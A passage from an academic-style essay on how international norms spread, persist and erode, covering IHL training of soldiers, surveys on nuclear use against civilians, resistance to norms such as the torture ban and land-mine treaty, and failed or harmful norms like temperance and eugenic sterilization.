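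This suggests that advocates could make progress by quantifying the benefits of their norm. The Bank's *World Development Report* for 1993 did something like this for health by measuring disease in years of healthy life lost, which let officials compare a vaccination program with a hospital. But the method favors whatever is easiest to measure, so advocates who adopt it may end up promoting a narrower norm than the one they started with.

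### Agendas and pathologies

International bureaucracies can also change the norms that states asked them to carry out. Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argued this in *Rules for the World* (2004), a study of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the UN refugee agency and the UN Secretariat. Governments defer to these bodies because they seem expert and impartial, and their staff can use that deference to define new problems and give themselves new tasks. The IMF, for example, started out helping countries through short-term payments difficulties and came to advise them on how to run much of their economies.

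Barnett and Finnemore call it a pathology when an organization's own rules and culture lead it to act against its purpose. The UN refugee agency exists partly to stop governments from sending refugees back to danger. Over time, its staff came to see return as the best solution for refugees and relaxed their view of what made a return voluntary. In the mid-1990s, the agency helped send Rohingya refugees from Bangladesh back to Burma, though many had good reason to fear returning.

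In Rwanda in 1994, UN officials applied the rules of peacekeeping, which required the consent of the parties and impartiality between them. These rules suited a civil war with a ceasefire to monitor, but they gave officials little reason to call for force when one side began to exterminate a minority. Powerful governments also did not want to intervene, so better rules might not have saved many people. Still, the case shows that staff can keep following a well-internalized norm in a situation where it does great harm.

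### From a treaty to a soldier's drill

The rule that protects civilians in war has passed through nearly all of these channels, and the Australian army is a useful example. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on civilians. It also forbids attacks on military targets if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The conventions and the protocol require states to teach the rules to their armed forces and make legal advisers available to commanders. Australia joined the protocol in 1991, made serious violations crimes under its own law in 2002, and published a manual on the law of armed conflict for its forces in 2006.

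Terry and McQuinn report that Australian and Philippine soldiers worried far more about punishment under national and military law than under international humanitarian law itself.

A legal adviser applies the manual to a particular attack. To test how much such advice counts, the researcher Andrew Bell, for this part of the ICRC study, asked Australian soldiers whether they would advise their commander to strike a hypothetical bomb-maker in a residential area, when the strike would probably kill civilians. One version of the question gave no further information. In others, the unit's legal officer thought the strike illegal, most of the unit thought it unethical, or both. Legal advice and comrades' opinions each influenced officers more than enlisted soldiers, and officers changed their views most when they heard both.

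Soldiers also have to remember the rule when they are exhausted. At the Royal Military College, which trains Australian officers, instructors ran a week-long exercise in which they gave cadets too little food and sleep, then tried to draw them into simulated unlawful acts. Many cadets went along. When the instructors later played anonymized recordings in class, the cadets were shocked and said the exercise had taught them more than any other about the need for firm principles before battle. The college has since made training under stress a regular part of its ethics program.

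The army reinforces this lesson through promotion, since a soldier's career depends partly on showing the values on its short official list. It added "respect" to the list in 2013, after a series of sexual abuse scandals.

Goddard and Larkin argue that the American air forces' commitment to precision bombing helped make the norm of distinguishing civilian from military targets the main standard by which people judge air attacks. In their view, the commitment did not come from a strengthening of that norm. This fits Finnemore and Sikkink's idea that procedures can change norms by accident.

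### What training changes

The Australian results come from a survey of 409 soldiers, and Bell also surveyed 1,030 members of the Philippine army. More intensive training was associated with greater acceptance of restraint in both armies. A mixture of briefings, discussion, case studies and field exercises worked best. Soldiers wanted instructors who had faced choices about restraint in combat. They generally gave poor ratings to teaching by military lawyers, which is a problem for armies that rely on lawyers to teach the law. Junior soldiers paid most attention to the example of their corporals and sergeants.

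The study also led the ICRC to reconsider its advice. A 2004 study had recommended that it teach the laws of war as law and avoid appeals to morality, because fighters' moral views shifted with the reasons for the war. Terry and McQuinn found instead that legal rules worked better when combined with values such as personal honor. The threat of military punishment strongly influenced soldiers, especially officers, but informal norms and "army values" influenced them more. Bell also varied how many of a soldier's comrades opposed a strike that would kill many civilians. Their opposition made soldiers more reluctant to support the strike, but raising the share of opponents above half had little further effect, so a trainer may not need to convince a whole unit.

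Bell (2024), in *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war*, compared three ways of becoming an American army officer. The Military Academy at West Point takes four years and includes many hours on the laws of war and military ethics. The other two routes, part-time training at civilian universities and a three-month officer school, teach the same principles much more briefly. Bell surveyed 1,126 trainees at the beginning or end of their courses and asked, among other things, whether they would risk their own unit's safety to limit civilian deaths.

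New trainees on all three routes were ambivalent or put their unit ahead of civilians. The shorter courses changed this slightly or not at all, but cadets finishing at West Point put civilians first. Civilian students showed no such shift during university, so age and education probably do not explain the cadets' shift. Even the shorter courses made trainees more willing to give up a military advantage to protect civilians. They apparently found it easier to accept a less successful mission than the death of a comrade.

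Answers in a classroom may not predict behavior in combat, so Bell also surveyed veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan. They reported that leaders from West Point enforced the laws of war more than other leaders did but were no stricter about other rules, which suggests that West Point does not simply produce stricter officers. West Point leaders also seemed to put more emphasis on ethics and on protecting civilians, but these differences were not statistically significant.

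Units whose leaders stressed ethics were much more likely to prioritize protecting civilians, even after Bell controlled for discipline, morale, enemy threat and several other factors. However, the same veterans described both the leader and the unit, so a veteran with fond memories of his unit may have described both favorably. Officers were also not randomly assigned to West Point, and people who choose to spend four years there may respond differently to training.

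The Australian army also shows the limits of these methods. In 2020 Australia's military inspector-general reported credible information that special forces soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan. In some cases, patrol commanders had allegedly told junior soldiers to shoot a prisoner as their first kill. Their army had a manual, legal officers and official values. Terry and McQuinn had already noted that special forces work in small, tight-knit units far from central command, where loyalty to comrades is especially strong. That loyalty can support the official rule, but it can also stop witnesses from speaking up.

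### Asking the public about Hiroshima

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino tested whether ordinary Americans have internalized the norms against using nuclear weapons and killing civilians by asking them to imagine a war with Iran. According to their later summary, *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, respondents chose between continuing a ground invasion that would kill about 20,000 American soldiers and dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city, which would kill about 100,000 civilians. Fifty-six percent preferred the bomb. When another group read that a conventional air strike would kill just as many Iranians, 67 percent preferred the strike.

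The difference of 11 percentage points suggests that some people object to nuclear weapons in particular, though it may reflect worries about fallout or retaliation as much as a taboo. A majority in both groups accepted destroying a city to save soldiers, and Sagan and Valentino concluded that Americans' commitment to protecting civilians is "shallow".

Americans are not unusual in this. *Kettles of Hawks*, a similar survey by Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino in four countries, found that Israelis were the most willing to use force in these ways and that the French were about as willing as Americans. Support fell as the number of civilian deaths rose. In experiments in the United States and India, described in The MIT Press Reader's *What Public Opinion Says About the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, respondents supported a nuclear attack by an ally as much as one by their own country, but were less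 supportive if any other country carried it out. People who had fully internalized a ban would presumably object to the attack whoever made it.

Charli Carpenter doubted the original result. In *The Stopping Power of Norms*, Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) repeated a key question with variations. They found that Americans strongly believe it is wrong to target civilians. Carpenter and Montgomery think a majority would probably oppose such an attack in real life. According to UMass Amherst, Carpenter's university, people were less likely to approve of the strike if they knew the Geneva Conventions, or if the researchers had first asked them to think about law and ethics, whether or not they knew the law.

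Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen argue in *Breaking Bad?* that such surveys can themselves prime people to accept war crimes. A question that presents destroying a city as one of two reasonable options may suggest to respondents that doing so is allowed. Sagan and Valentino replied that the level of support was still "deeply troubling" and called for research on ways to reduce it.

The two sides agree on more than it seems. If people reject the strike once reminded of the law, they hold the norm, but not as automatically as the life-cycle model describes. An article on Lawfare, a national security website, quotes Nina Tannenwald's demanding standard for a taboo, which includes "unthinkingness" and "taken-for-grantedness". Public attitudes to nuclear weapons clearly fall short of that. A norm can still work when people need reminding of it, provided it is someone's job to remind them, and this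 is much of what a legal adviser does.

These surveys also poll people who would not make the decision. Inkstick's *Israel and the Nuclear Norm* raises this objection, since elites control nuclear policy. Sagan and Valentino conclude, as quoted in Stanford FSI's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war*, that public opinion would be unlikely to restrain a president who was considering a nuclear strike. That conclusion does not address whether officers and officials would object.

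Bell's results suggest that some officers might object, though a president could replace those who did. The new trainees he studied, like Sagan and Valentino's respondents, tended to put American soldiers ahead of foreign civilians, and four years at West Point changed that. So the norm of protecting civilians may be much better established in parts of the military profession than among the public.

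### How a routine norm comes undone

Professions pass on harmful norms as effectively as good ones. New recruits in many armies go through humiliating initiations, which older soldiers defend as a way to build loyalty. Australia held 11 formal investigations into this and other military abuse between 1971 and 2009, but new cases kept appearing. The official rule was clear throughout, but recruits learned from the soldiers around them how seriously to take it. Rewriting the manual therefore changes only part of what the profession teaches.

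Governments can also close the offices that maintain a norm. The US Defense Department opened a center in 2023 to help commanders avoid harming civilians. In 2025 the department's new leadership moved to close the center and dismissed the top lawyers of the army and the air force. Officers who had already learned to take care with civilians did not immediately forget it. But without the office and its procedures, fewer people have the time or authority to raise concerns about civilian harm, and their successors may never learn to do so.

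A norm that everyone takes for granted may be poorly defended, because donors and campaigners move on to causes that still need them and the people who remember why the rule exists retire. An official who has only ever known the rule may have no good answer when a minister asks why it should apply in an emergency. Lucrecia García Iommi, in *Norm internalisation revisited* (2020), argues that disputes over a norm continue even at internalization, the last stage of the life cycle, so reaching that stage does not guarantee that the norm will last. The US government's use of torture after 2001 is the best-known example of a settled ban quickly coming into question.

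The ICRC has avoided some of this danger by never treating its work as finished. According to Bell, it and other organizations still train hundreds of thousands of soldiers and fighters every year, more than 150 years after the first Geneva Convention. Each new group of recruits has to learn the rules.

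## How opponents block, weaken or reverse a norm

The life-cycle model calls people who promote a norm "norm entrepreneurs" but has no term for people who resist it. Bloomfield (2015), in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, proposes "norm antipreneur" for an actor who defends an established norm or practice against challengers. He thinks neglect of antipreneurs has biased research, because scholars mostly studied norms that spread, especially liberal ones, and this made resistance look futile and unenlightened. But antipreneurs can also defend liberal norms, as a government does when it resists a campaign to permit torture.

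### The advantages of defending existing practice

Norm entrepreneurs have to show that existing practice is wrong and that their norm would be better. Antipreneurs need to defeat only one of these claims. They can dismiss the campaigners as alarmist, which often works because most people prefer to carry on with an existing rule unless it has failed catastrophically. Bloomfield takes this point from the political scientist Jeffrey Legro, who also argues that an old rule can survive even a catastrophe if no credible alternative is ready. Opponents can also easily find faults in a new norm because it is untested.

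Opponents can also reply with a frame of their own. Activists proposed worldwide labor standards to protect vulnerable workers. Their opponents, mainly in developing countries, called the standards a new form of protectionism that the rich North was imposing on the South, and the activists largely failed.

If a proposal reaches negotiations, antipreneurs can use the voting rules to block it. States have usually designed international organizations to protect their sovereignty, so change often requires consensus, a large majority or the absence of a veto. Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons have benefited from such a rule for over a decade.

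Resistance can continue after states have adopted a norm, as it did with the "responsibility to protect". In 2005 all UN members agreed that each state must protect its people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that other states should step in if it fails. Two years later, a mission from the UN Human Rights Council used similar language in a critical report on Darfur, a region of Sudan where government forces and militias were killing civilians. Sudan rallied Arab and Asian governments to block discussion of the report, and the council set up another group, whose report did not mention the responsibility to protect. China argued that the Security Council should not invoke the norm while states still disagreed about what it meant. Opponents in the General Assembly's budget committee delayed money for a special adviser on the norm until 2010.

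Bloomfield thinks such maneuvers matter because a new norm gains strength from precedents. Each time opponents stop states from applying the norm, they prevent a new precedent.

A crisis can help a norm's supporters or its opponents. After Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, threatened the rebellious city of Benghazi in 2011, the Security Council authorized force to protect civilians. Supporters of the responsibility to protect celebrated this as a decisive precedent. But NATO's intervention ended with Gaddafi's overthrow, years of chaos followed, and Russia and China cited the intervention as a reason to block action in Syria.

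Sometimes opponents concede a little to avoid conceding more. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, some accounting firms and credit rating agencies promoted "moral" financial products while resisting stricter regulation. Bloomfield calls such actors "creative resisters".

### Rival networks and the whaling ban

In *The Global Right Wing and the Clash of World Politics* (2012), Clifford Bob doubted that a norm's promoters and opponents use very different methods. He studied the American gun lobby's fight against international gun control and evangelical Christian groups' opposition to gay rights. Both these groups and their liberal rivals built networks of allies abroad, looked for sympathetic forums and attacked their opponents' reputations. Each side also answered the other's frames, so campaigners should expect even a persuasive frame to be attacked.

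Bloomfield replies that Bob chose issues with few established international rules. Where a rule is well established, the side defending it has an advantage, which can be large, as in whaling. The International Whaling Commission can change its catch limits only with three-quarters of the votes. Opponents of whaling reached that threshold by bringing in new members, which helped raise membership from 17 in 1979 to 39 in 1982, when the commission voted to suspend commercial whaling. The whaling states then needed three-quarters of the votes to lift the ban.

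Japan tried the same method. By 2015 the commission had 89 members, split about evenly. To reach three-quarters of the votes, the whaling side needed about 89 new members, all of them on its side. Bloomfield estimates that it needed about 45, but that would have given it only two-thirds. In 2019 Japan left the commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

### Disputes over application and disputes over validity

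Contestation, or open dispute over a norm, does not always mean the norm is failing. The political scientist Antje Wiener argues that officials and lawyers from different countries bring different assumptions to the same text, so they are bound to disagree about what it means. Stimmer, in *The Politics of International Norms*, also regards contestation as a regular part of international politics. Wiener argues that it can strengthen a norm, because governments are more likely to consider a rule legitimate if they have had a say in its meaning. She expects this benefit mainly when governments deal with each other regularly over a long period, and she accepts that there can be too much contestation, though she does not specify how much.

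In *Things We Lost in the Fire*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) argue that a dispute's effect on a norm depends on the type of dispute. In a dispute over application, the parties accept the norm but disagree about whether it covers a particular case or what it requires there. In a dispute over validity, somebody denies that the norm should bind anyone. They think disputes over application usually make a norm clearer, while disputes over validity tend to weaken it. They expect more disputes over application when a norm is abstract or requires states to act, since a duty to act leaves open who must act and how.

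Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's main example of a norm that survives dispute is the responsibility to protect. When a cyclone struck Myanmar in 2008 and its military rulers refused foreign help, France's foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, proposed invoking the norm. Other governments disagreed, and the argument made it clearer that the norm does not generally cover natural disasters. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann found that even after the intervention in Libya, hardly anyone denied that states have a responsibility to protect their people.

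Bloomfield thinks opponents are keeping the same norm weak. An antipreneur who wants a norm to fail can accept that it is valid in principle and still object to every proposed use. This seems a serious problem for Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's view, at least for new norms. By the end of 2014, more than 200,000 people had died in Syria's war without an intervention, and agreement that Syria had a duty to protect them had done little to help.

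The whaling dispute shifted from how the ban should be applied to whether there should be a ban at all. Commercial whaling had stopped by the end of the 1980s, partly because the United States threatened sanctions. The ban still allowed whaling for scientific research, and in 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's program did not fit that exception. Whaling states and their allies also increasingly objected to the ban itself, complaining that Westerners were deciding what the rest of the world could eat.

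*International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) later compared six cases and again found that norms usually weakened when challengers attacked their core claims. Norms usually survived disputes over how to apply them, unless these became permanent. In the four modern cases, which included whaling and the torture ban, challengers moved from disputing application to attacking core claims because they doubted that international institutions followed fair procedures. Whaling states had some grounds for such doubts, given how their opponents had won the vote in 1982. In the two historical cases, privateering and the transatlantic slave trade, the challengers' relative power mattered instead.

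### Torture after 2001

*How Norms Die* (2014), an essay on American torture and assassination policy, points out that most research on norms had assumed that they grow stricter over time. The ban on torture was among the best established human rights norms when the US government began to evade it after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The CIA used waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning, and other brutal methods. In August 2002, Justice Department lawyers advised that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of a serious injury such as organ failure. President George W. Bush maintained that the United States did not torture.

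The political scientist Ryder McKeown argued in 2009 that officials who challenge an internalized norm can start a crisis of legitimacy that leads to the norm's slow death. He says that even well-defended norms "will always lose some salience just in virtue of being publicly challenged". Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, who quote this passage, disagree. A government that denies torturing people still accepts that torture is wrong, and if other states condemn what it did, the ban may even strengthen.

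The 2002 memo shows a weakness in their argument. Its narrow definition of torture looked like part of a dispute over application, but it allowed interrogators to do almost anything short of causing the worst injuries. A government can empty a norm of most of its content in this way while still endorsing it. The memo also argued that necessity or self-defense could excuse a violation, and that the law against torture might be unconstitutional if it restricted interrogations the president had ordered as commander in chief. That last claim is closer to a dispute over validity.

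Later events only partly support McKeown. Officials did reopen a question that had seemed settled, as McKeown argued, but the ban survived. President Barack Obama banned the CIA's methods in January 2009, and Congress wrote limits on interrogation into law in 2015. As a presidential candidate, Donald Trump went further than Bush by promising to bring back waterboarding and "a hell of a lot worse", but the legal limits remained in place after he was elected. However, nobody was prosecuted for authorizing the program, so a future official has less reason to fear the consequences of starting another.

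### Whether norms die

Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn argued in 2012 that norms decay when states break them and go unpunished. They consider a norm gone once people no longer describe such conduct as a violation. Their examples include the norms against hiring mercenaries and against unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines sink merchant ships without warning.

Panke and Petersohn also explain that when challengers are stronger than defenders, a precise norm is likely to disappear if its wider environment is changing, because states cannot reinterpret it to fit the new circumstances. A vague norm in a stable environment is more likely to survive in some form.

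In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) reexamined the norms on mercenaries, submarines and torture, along with the norm that states should formally declare war, and concluded that none had died. They think scholars who declare norms dead are wrong to treat each norm in isolation, because it is usually part of a larger set of rules that helps to sustain it, and wrong to judge it by compliance, which rises and falls over the years. Norms may become obsolete, or states may modify or replace them, but norms seldom "cease to exist in any form".

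Much of this disagreement is about what counts as the death of a norm. A 1936 agreement forbade submarines from sinking merchant ships without first getting the people on board to safety, but Germany and the United States both broke this rule in the Second World War. If navies had come to see such attacks as normal, the norm was dead by Panke and Petersohn's test. Percy and Sandholtz can point out that the wider rules protecting civilians at sea survived.

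Percy and Sandholtz count a norm as dead only if the activity it regulates disappears, as rules for ransoming knights disappeared along with knights. Almost no norm can meet that standard. But if states replaced a rule that protects merchant sailors with one that let submarines sink their ships, the sailors would be as badly off as if the norm had died.

Panke and Petersohn's test is more useful because it is based on whether people still recognize a breach. But it can describe only the present, and a norm that looks dead may recover. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann also consider compliance. In their view, a norm is eroding when breaches become widespread and people stop calling them breaches.

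### Withdrawals from the land-mine treaty

Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland were the first states to leave the land-mine treaty, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect at the end of 2025 (Lithuania's on December 27), followed by Finland's on January 10, 2026, and Poland's on February 20.

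All five cited the threat from Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. In UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*, the Polish lawmaker Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska says Ukraine used almost three million mines at the start of the invasion and considerably delayed the Russian advance. She argues that if war came to Poland, there would be mines on its territory anyway, and the only question was whether some would be Polish. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said Poland could mine its eastern border within 48 hours if a threat arose, according to Mail.ru's *СМИ: Польша может заминировать границы с Россией и Белоруссией* (2026). Mediafax's *O armă interzisă de zeci de ani revine în Europa* reports that Finland's army promised to place any mines responsibly, map them precisely and plan for their removal.

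Ukraine could not leave in the same way because, under the treaty, a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it would instead "suspend" the treaty during the war. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) calls the suspension unlawful and reports that Ukraine has since produced and used new mines, including some delivered by drones. The wartime rule was probably meant to stop states from abandoning the ban when they most wanted mines. But it also gives a government that fears attack a reason to leave in peacetime, since it cannot leave once it is at war.

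Not all other parties accepted the argument from geography. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said in April 2025 that he regretted Finland's decision, and that weaker commitment would reduce the stigma on mines and make it easier for warring groups elsewhere to use them. Simone Wisotzki, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, told the broadcaster DW that Europe had set a "dangerous precedent" for other members facing extreme situations.

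Some states joined the Mine Ban Treaty while others were leaving. Lebanon had for years cited its security situation as a reason for not joining, but it joined on May 1, 2026, during an armed conflict, as Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) notes. The Marshall Islands and Tonga had joined in 2025. The treaty now has 162 parties, only four fewer than the 166 it had before the withdrawals took effect.

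The five governments present their case as an exception. They argue only that countries next to Russia need mines, and they followed the treaty's procedure for leaving. This sounds like a dispute over how the ban applies, but a state that says it needs mines against a dangerous neighbor is disputing one of the ban's central claims, even if it means only its own border. The treaty forbids anti-personnel mines in all circumstances and allows no reservations because its supporters believed that the harm to civilians outweighs any military use. When the United States asked for an exception for Korea in 1997, the other governments refused.

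The case fits part of Panke and Petersohn's explanation. The ban is precise, so the five governments could not reinterpret it to allow minefields along the Russian border, and Russia's invasion had changed the circumstances. But the five states are hardly stronger than the 162 that remain, although powerful states outside the treaty also keep mines. The withdrawals have damaged the norm, but they do not show that it is dying. It would be a worse sign if the remaining parties stopped objecting to Ukraine's use of mines. Many of them support Ukraine and so have a reason to stay quiet.

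Casualty numbers are a poor measure of the norm's strength. Mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. But Myanmar, which never joined the treaty, had the most casualties of any country, and explosives left over from earlier fighting hurt some of the people counted.

### Cycles and processes

In 2008, Wayne Sandholtz replaced the sequence of stages with a repeating cycle. General rules never fit every situation, so people dispute how they apply. They argue from precedents, and the outcome changes the rule, which leads to new disputes.

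His main case is the organized looting of art in war. For centuries victors took what they liked, and Napoleon's France looted much of Europe. After his defeat in 1815, the victims recovered their treasures and disagreed about whether to loot France in return. Britain, which had lost nothing, argued successfully against it. States gradually wrote the new norm into treaties. The Nazis then broke it on an enormous scale, but the Western Allies defended it in 1945, and Sandholtz thinks it emerged stronger. (The Soviet Union took a great deal of German art anyway.)

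The cycle explains how a norm can recover after it seemed to have collapsed, and why the same people may promote a norm and later defend it. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, for example, was a norm entrepreneur in the 1990s and is now an antipreneur. The three-stage model does not account for this change of role. But Sandholtz's model may exaggerate how much norms change. Bloomfield points out that overturning the right to loot in 1815 was a very different kind of change from strengthening the ban later.

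Mona Lena Krook and Jacqui True proposed in 2012 treating norms as processes rather than finished things. They studied two norms that the United Nations promotes, gender balance in decision-making and "gender mainstreaming", which means considering how every policy affects women and men. Both spread widely while people still argued about what they meant. Krook and True think such norms spread partly because they are vague enough for governments with different aims to adopt them. Their explanation contradicts the hypothesis that clear norms do best, unless much of the adoption was shallow.

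Their approach explains how two governments can adopt gender mainstreaming and mean different things by it, which a count of adopting states does not show. One may set up a powerful ministry while the other adds a paragraph to its planning documents. In the life-cycle model, both are adopters of the same norm. However, if a norm is whatever its users currently make of it, it is difficult to say when they have abandoned it.

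## What failed and harmful norms show about the theory

Krook and True, like Sandholtz, disagree with Finnemore and Sikkink about how norms develop, but all of them draw mainly on norms that much of the world came to accept. Critics have complained that researchers mostly study successful campaigns and norms that the researchers themselves approve of.

In a 1996 essay on a set of studies of norms and national security, Paul Kowert and Jeffrey Legro argued that the research was biased toward norms that had worked and did little to explain where norms come from. Checkel (1998), in *The Constructive Turn in International Relations Theory*, likewise argued that constructivists typically fail to explain how norms arise and change, or why the same norm has more effect in one country than in another. Part of the problem was that many studies covered only one country or issue, so he welcomed Audie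 Klotz's book on the struggle against apartheid, which compared several countries.

The second complaint, Bloomfield's later charge of bias toward liberal norms, is less fair to the field's founders. Becker wrote about the punishment of marijuana users, and Nadelmann went on to campaign against drug laws. Finnemore and Sikkink also say that no norm is bad from the point of view of those who promote it. Norms of racial superiority and imperialism were powerful, they write, because some groups thought them right, while others took them for granted or had no choice. But they draw their examples mainly from women's rights and the laws of war, which nearly all their readers support.

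### What a study of successes cannot show

Suppose that 20 of 100 campaigns for new norms succeeded (all the numbers here are invented). Sixteen of the 20 successful campaigns framed their cause skilfully, and so did 64 of the 80 that failed.

| | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilful framing | 16 | 64 | 20% |
| No skilful framing | 4 | 16 | 20% |

Suppose 80 percent of norm campaigns use skilful framing, and a campaign has a 20 percent chance of success with or without it. Framing then makes no difference to success, but a researcher who studies only the successes will find it in 80 percent of them and may well conclude that it matters a great deal.

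The researcher would have found the same 80 percent if skilful framing had been very useful. If only 24 of the 80 failed campaigns had framed their cause well, the success rate would be 40 percent with skilful framing (16 of 40) and about 7 percent without it (4 of 60). She would also have found 80 percent if skilful framing did harm. If 76 of the failed campaigns had used it, the success rate would be about 17 percent with it (16 of 92) and 50 percent without it (4 of 8). The successes are the same in all three cases, so she cannot work out which case is hers by studying the successes alone.

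Studies of successes are still useful. The four campaigns that won without skilful framing show that a campaign can succeed without it. A historian can also sometimes trace how an argument changed a minister's mind, which is evidence that it worked in that case, but she cannot tell from successes alone how much the argument usually helps. Finnemore and Sikkink note that most accounts of how norms originate stress chance and favorable events as well as human effort. If that is right, some failed campaigns probably did everything the successful ones did.

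### Temperance

The campaign against alcohol makes a good comparison with suffrage because many of the same people worked on both. Stanton and Anthony founded a women's temperance society in New York in 1852, long before they became famous for demanding the vote. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union, founded in 1874, became international in the 1880s. Its New Zealand branch led the campaign that in 1893 made the country the first to let women vote in national elections. The temperance movement therefore had both experienced norm entrepreneurs and an organizational platform that reached several continents.

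It also had some success. Russia in 1914, Iceland in 1915, Norway in 1916, Finland in 1919 and the United States in 1920 each banned some or all alcoholic drinks. But these five were only about a twelfth of the world's states, and by 1935 they had dropped all their bans except Iceland's on strong beer.

To explain why women's suffrage spread internationally and temperance did not, Finnemore and Sikkink cite Keck and Sikkink's claim that norms about preventing bodily harm or ensuring legal equality are especially likely to spread. Suffrage was about legal equality, whereas temperance supposedly involved neither.

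The campaigners themselves would have disagreed, since much of their literature was about drunken men who beat their wives and drank the money for their children's food. Finnemore and Sikkink think Keck and Sikkink's claim may explain why norms against smoking grew stronger, even though the causal chain from someone else's cigarette to lung cancer is hardly short. It would therefore be inconsistent to exclude alcohol because the drinker's own choices lengthen the chain from selling a bottle to injuring a child. If a long chain disqualifies only the cause that failed, the claim only labels the outcomes.

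The theory has even more trouble explaining the difference between alcohol and opium. The Temperance Union circulated a petition worldwide asking governments to act against both. Both substances ruined some of their users and impoverished families, so the two causes met Keck and Sikkink's conditions about equally well. Yet twelve states signed a convention to control opium at The Hague in 1912, and the peace treaties after the First World War obliged their signatories to ratify it. States made no comparable treaty on alcohol except for Africa, where the colonial powers agreed in 1890 and again in 1919 to restrict the trade in spirits.

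A likelier explanation is that powerful states had more to lose from a ban on alcohol than from a ban on opium. Their own citizens drank, while most of the world's opium smokers lived in Asia. Russia's vodka monopoly brought in more than a quarter of the state's revenue before the war. Wine exporters also pressed countries that had banned alcohol. Spain, which bought much of Iceland's salted fish, threatened to tax it heavily unless Iceland allowed Spanish wine, and Iceland gave way in 1922. States outside the norm were punishing one that had adopted it, which is the reverse of the socialization the theory describes.

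This explanation also comes after the event, and it would be easy to find others, but someone could have used it in 1900. Drink taxes and wine exports were in the official statistics, so an observer could have listed the governments that stood to lose from a ban and noticed that they included most of the great powers. Nobody could have looked up in the same way whether the causal chain from drink to injury was short enough.

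### Children born of wartime rape

Governments at least considered the case for temperance. Causes that never get that far are harder to study because they leave few records. Carpenter's *Forgetting Children Born of War* examines one of them. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s, an unknown number of women gave birth after soldiers raped them. Some of the children were abandoned or killed, and Croatia at first denied citizenship and schooling to those whose mothers were refugees there. In 2001, Norwegian activists estimated that about 500,000 people then alive had been born of wartime rape, exploitation or other relations between soldiers and local women.

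Carpenter chose the case because theories of advocacy implied that campaigners would take it up. The victims were children, who are especially innocent and vulnerable. The harm to them fell within existing human rights law, including the Convention on the Rights of the Child, and journalists wrote about them a good deal. Norm entrepreneurs had also taken up their cause. *Governing the global agenda* (Carpenter 2012) describes a meeting in Cologne in December 2006, where activists from several countries gathered to plan a strategy. Still, by early 2009 the major organizations for children in war had not made these children a specific category of concern, although they had done so for child soldiers and other groups.

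Her explanation is that blaming someone for one wrong can draw attention away from another. Women's organizations and lawyers had worked hard to have rape recognized as a weapon of war, with the raped woman as its victim. Nationalists described the same rapes as an attack on their ethnic group. In both accounts, children born of the rapes appeared as a consequence or evidence of the crime, and seldom as people with their own claims. To press those claims, an advocate might have had to criticize a traumatized mother who did not want her baby, or the community that shunned them both.

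Carpenter, in *Where is the Global Attention to Children Born of War?*, describes how the children fell between organizations, with some groups regarding them as a matter for child protection agencies. Practitioners also disagreed about whether naming the children as a category would help them more than reaching them through existing programs. *Studying Issue (Non)-Adoption in Transnational Advocacy Networks* (2007), based on focus groups with humanitarian workers, concludes that whether campaigners adopt an issue depends more on dynamics across their networks than on those within any one network.

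The life-cycle model is consistent with this failure, since it holds that every norm needs an organizational platform and this one lacked a strong one, but that mostly restates what happened. Carpenter's account is more informative because it implies that an issue will struggle to gain support whenever taking it up would embarrass a cause the network already supports. Other researchers can check this against other neglected groups. The same organizations' reluctance to campaign against infant male circumcision seems to fit. Like other explanations drawn from a single case, Carpenter's is weaker because she knew the outcome when she looked for the reason.

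The outcome has also changed. In April 2019 the UN Security Council, in a resolution on sexual violence in war, asked the secretary-general to report on children born of it. Governments are still far from following a norm on the issue, but a researcher who classed it as a failure in 2009 might now class it as a slowly emerging norm. Women's suffrage would also have looked like a failure in 1890.

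### Compulsory sterilization

In the first half of the twentieth century, many governments came to believe that a modern state should stop certain people from having children. Eugenicists, who wanted to improve the human population by controlling who reproduced, held that mental illness, "feeble-mindedness" and crime were largely hereditary. They proposed sterilizing people thought to carry these traits, without their consent if necessary.

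| Date | Places that passed sterilization laws |
|---|---|
| 1907–1937 | About thirty US states, beginning with Indiana |
| 1928–1933 | The Canadian provinces of Alberta and British Columbia, the Swiss canton of Vaud |
| 1929–1938 | Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Iceland |
| 1933 | Germany |
| 1936 | Estonia |
| 1940 | Japan |

The sterilization laws varied. Denmark's first one was formally voluntary, though inmates of institutions could not easily refuse. Under the German law, doctors sterilized about 400,000 people.

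The promoters of eugenics worked much as the founders of the Red Cross had. They set up a research office in New York State in 1910 and held international congresses in London and New York. In 1922 Harry Laughlin, who worked at the office, published a model sterilization law for legislators to copy, and the German law of 1933 resembled it. German eugenicists also cited results from California, which had sterilized more people than any other American state.

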